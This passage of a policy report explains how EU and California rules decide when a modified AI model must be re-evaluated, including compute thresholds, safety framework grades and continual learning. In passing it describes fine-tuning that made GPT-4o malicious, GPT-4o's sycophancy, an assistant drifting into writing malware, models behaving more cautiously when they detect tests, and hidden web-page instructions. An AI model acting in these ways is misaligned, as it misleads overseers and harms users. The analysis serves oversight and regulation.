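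The Omnibus also added a rule that applies to a system in its present form, whether or not it has been modified. From 2 December 2026, the Act will ban systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose and those that lack adequate safeguards even though such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. A company therefore could not defend a function like Grok's image editing by calling it a minor modification. Somebody still has to test the system or receive complaints to discover a violation.

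### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

Separate rules for *general-purpose models*, such as the language models behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. These rules treat a model's original developer differently from other companies that modify it.

When the developer trains its own model further, the Commission regards the result as the same model, so the developer's existing duties continue and no new set begins. If the model poses *systemic risk*, meaning that its advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm, the developer must assess that risk throughout the model's life.

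Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The law firm Freshfields explains that the Commission assumes such a change when

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations used in training. If a company does not know and cannot estimate the original figure, it instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

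The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. For modifications above it, the new provider's documentation, training data summary and copyright policy need to cover only the modification. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, if the original model carries systemic risk, the new provider takes on all the duties that come with that risk, including notifying the Commission.

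The threshold is easy to apply and spares small companies the duties of a large developer, but it is a poor guide to whether a model's behaviour has changed. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and a customer fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each. If both go through their data once, compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the customer uses about one five-millionth of the developer's compute. The customer could train on nearly five trillion tokens before reaching the threshold. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o give malicious answers to unrelated questions by fine-tuning it on only 6,000 examples.

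A company below the threshold has therefore avoided certain legal duties, but it has learned nothing about whether the earlier safety tests still apply.

### What companies promise and who decides

The companies' own rules, known as frontier safety frameworks, describe how a company will identify dangerous capabilities in its models and what it will do about them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of twelve companies for the organisation SaferAI.

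Both laws rely on these documents. Developers of models with systemic risk can show compliance with the EU's rules by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit a framework to the AI Office. The code also covers updates to their model reports. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the framework must state who in the company is responsible for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. It should then at least be possible to identify who is responsible for a decision not to re-test.

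SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This could reward vague frameworks, because it is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to repeat its safety tests after every fine-tune than a promise to re-test "as appropriate".

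The grading used 65 criteria, which the team adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under these criteria, a company should choose measurable signs of danger and set a level for each. If a model reaches that level, the company's safeguards must meet a matching standard, and if they cannot, the company should pause. The company should also keep checking its safeguards after release, because new attacks or better software around a model can defeat them even if the model stays the same.

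Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%). The table gives the median score in each part of the grading and the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best practice found for every criterion.

| Part of the grading | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
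| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The detailed results show why outsiders would find it hard to predict when a company will re-evaluate a model. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including a pause in development, and it is not clear who has the final say. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive in charge of risk, while Cohere, G42 and Microsoft scored 25% and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Several companies measure their risk against competitors', so they could all lower their standards together.

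Most companies also scored near zero on looking for risks they had not already listed. This matters especially after a modification, which may introduce a fault that no test covers, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy.

Stelling and colleagues graded what companies promise in their frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scores also involve judgement, and the grading standard comes largely from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the graders. The scores apply to the versions in force at the time. Some companies had already weakened earlier commitments without clear justification. Like a changed model, a framework rewritten since the grading needs to be evaluated again.

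Frameworks and laws can use four main kinds of trigger for a new evaluation, and each has its own blind spot.

| Trigger | Main advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Easy to count | Small fine-tunes, new instructions and new tools |
| Elapsed time | Nobody has to judge the change | A harmful change soon after the last evaluation |
| Measured capability | Closely related to the danger | Faults that the measurement does not cover |
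| New tools or access | Catches changes that leave the weights alone | Fine-tuning |

A capability trigger also has the practical drawback that the company must test the modified model to find out whether it needs a full evaluation. This can still save effort if the first test is short and inexpensive, but a separate rule is needed on when to run that test.

### One update under each rule

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, and the model carries systemic risk. Another company fine-tunes it with 5% of the original training compute and gives it a web-browsing tool. In 2028, when the EU's rules for hiring systems will apply, the company puts the modified model into a hiring system that has already passed a conformity assessment. The system can now look up applicants online.

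| Rule | Triggered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU: substantial modification | Probably | Accuracy may change for some groups of applicants, and browsing brings in information that the first assessment did not cover |
| The same rule, if the first assessment included both changes | Probably not | The provider planned them, provided the results stay within the assessed limits |
| The same rule, for a general chatbot instead of a hiring system | No | The chatbot is not high-risk and has no conformity assessment to repeat |
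| EU: one-third threshold, original compute known | No | 5% is less than a third |
| EU: one-third threshold, original compute unknown | Yes | 5 × 10²⁴ operations is more than a third of 10²⁵ |
| EU: original developer makes the update itself | No new model | Its duty to assess systemic risk continues |
| California: SB 53, if the original developer releases the update | Unclear | It depends on whether the model counts as "substantially modified" |
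| A developer's own framework | Depends on the wording | "As appropriate" leaves the choice to the developer |

The one-third threshold can give two results for the same update. A third of the original model's training compute is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than the 5 × 10²⁴ the company used. But if the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold drops to 3.3 × 10²⁴, and the company becomes a provider with all the duties for systemic risk. The result changes in the same way for a 5% fine-tune of any systemic-risk model whose training took more than about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer can prevent this problem for its customers by publishing the model's training compute.

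The browsing tool adds no training compute, so it doesn't count toward the threshold, though it may well be the riskier half of the update. With it, the system could find an applicant's old posts or medical history, or follow instructions hidden in a web page. The tool does count under the rule on substantial modification, but only because the company uses the model for hiring.

CERRE notes that a general chatbot with tools and the ability to plan might start doing high-risk tasks that nobody deployed it for. For instance, a manager who asks it to organise some CVs might receive a ranking of the candidates. The Act's duties depend on a system's intended purpose, and in this case nobody has clearly chosen one. CERRE also finds it unclear whether staff turn a general assistant into a hiring system when they use it to summarise or compare applicants, even if it has no new tools.

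### Models that learn during use

All these rules depend on people being able to say which version of a model they mean. *Continual learning* would make that uncertain, because the model's weights would change while people were using it. Today, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a developer usually trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and releases it. The weights then stay the same until the next update. A chatbot that remembers a user's name stores it as text outside the weights, so remembering it doesn't change them.

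The initiative gives the hypothetical example of a programming assistant that learns each time a user accepts, rejects or corrects its suggestions. Before release, it refuses to write malware. Some users then object, explaining that they are security professionals, which is often true. The assistant learns that giving way tends to satisfy people, and gradually refuses less. It may also learn new methods of attack from legitimate discussions between experts. After six months, the evaluation no longer describes the model accurately, although nobody has attacked the model or decided to change it.

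The existing triggers would do little about this. Each correction uses a negligible amount of compute, and there is no new release to report on. The substantial modification trigger applies to a single change, but here there may be millions of changes, none of which matters much alone. The EU's exemption for planned learning does offer a way to regulate such a system, because the provider can commit to limits on its performance, but those limits work only if somebody keeps measuring that performance.

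The initiative's scenario is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how fast a real model would drift. As of January 2026, the initiative considered continual learning at scale still some way off for the most advanced models. Simpler systems already learn from users, and Brecker and colleagues give Netflix's recommendations as an example. They conclude from their interviews that such systems need continuous assessment, but that this is possible only to a limited extent.

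Detecting a model's errors late can be expensive even when the model does not learn. The American property company Zillow used an algorithm to value the houses it bought, and did not adjust it to a changing market. Brecker and colleagues report that the algorithm overestimated prices, that Zillow noticed late, and that the loss was $304 million.

### Limits on drift, update logs and continuous certification

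One option is to require re-evaluation whenever a model moves more than a set, measurable distance from the version that passed the evaluation. This distance has to measure differences in behaviour, because a change of a given size in the weights can affect one model's output far more than another's, as with the two-weight models. So far, limits on weight changes have been proven to preserve performance only for tasks much simpler than a chatbot's.

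Testers could instead use the drift statistic, which counts changed outcomes, to compare the current model with the evaluated version. If each day's learning changes the outcome of a different 0.1% of requests, comparing the model with the previous day's version always shows a 0.1% change. Comparing it with the evaluated version shows a 5% change after 50 days and an 18% change after 180, so a 5% limit would require a new evaluation at day 50.

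Developers could also keep logs of what a model learned and when. After an accident, investigators could use them to trace the harm to the original training or to later learning. If the developer also saves regular copies of the weights, it can use the logs to find the last good version and go back to it. Logs are less useful for preventing harm, because a reviewer might read the whole log and notice nothing wrong, as with the number sequences that passed on misalignment.

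*Continuous certification* would replace a single approval with permanent monitoring, and regulators would see the model's behaviour as it happened. The initiative warns that the model might learn from the tests and behave more cautiously whenever a conversation looked like one. Testers can prevent the model from learning from the tests by testing a frozen copy of its current weights. That copy may still behave more cautiously when tested, because the model may already have learned to recognise tests from other conversations.

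The larger obstacle is the amount of testing. Running the 3,000-request test every day to check for a one-in-1,000 failure would take about 1.1 million requests a year, for only one kind of failure. A daily test that wrongly reports a decline 5% of the time would also raise about 18 false alarms a year. Testers could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but they would then miss more real declines.

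The initiative also suggests keeping the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn, or monitoring the internal mechanisms behind refusals. Checking 50 known features after each update could be much quicker than testing thousands of prompts, and might reveal damage before users notice it. This assumes that researchers have found all the features that matter. The initiative acknowledges that the tools do not exist yet and that none of its proposals is fully developed.

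A simpler option, already available, is for the developer to collect what the model would have learned, apply it to a copy weekly or monthly, and release the copy only if it passes the tests. The model adapts more slowly, but each test result again applies to an identifiable version.

### How broad the triggers should be

CERRE argues that only a narrow set of changes should require a new assessment. Providers update AI systems constantly, and some would stop improving them if too many updates had to be assessed. If a company releases an update every two weeks and each needs a six-week assessment, three assessments have to run at once all year. The company could combine its updates into larger ones, but fixes would then reach users later. Broad rules could also turn many ordinary users of general-purpose AI into providers of high-risk systems. CERRE received support or input from Apple, Booking.com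 and Microsoft, which may prefer fewer assessments, although it says they bear no responsibility for the paper.

Requiring a full evaluation before a model is changed can delay urgent repairs. If OpenAI had needed one before withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, people would have been left with that version for longer. An exception for urgent repairs would solve this, provided the company had to test the repair soon afterwards.

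The case for broad triggers is that people often misjudge which changes are small, as Boeing did with MCAS. With a narrow trigger, the company usually judges first whether it needs an assessment, and it wants to avoid one. It can also divide a large change into several small ones. To guard against this, CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification. It adds that regulators should weigh the benefit against the extra work for companies.

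A re-evaluation rule can reasonably cover more kinds of changes if it requires less work for each one. Few companies could afford a full conformity assessment after every prompt edit, but most could record the edit and rerun a fixed set of tests. It makes sense to require this first step even for apparently small changes, because without it the company has no evidence that a change was minor. A poor result would then lead to a fuller evaluation. Adding tools or groups of users would still require new tests.
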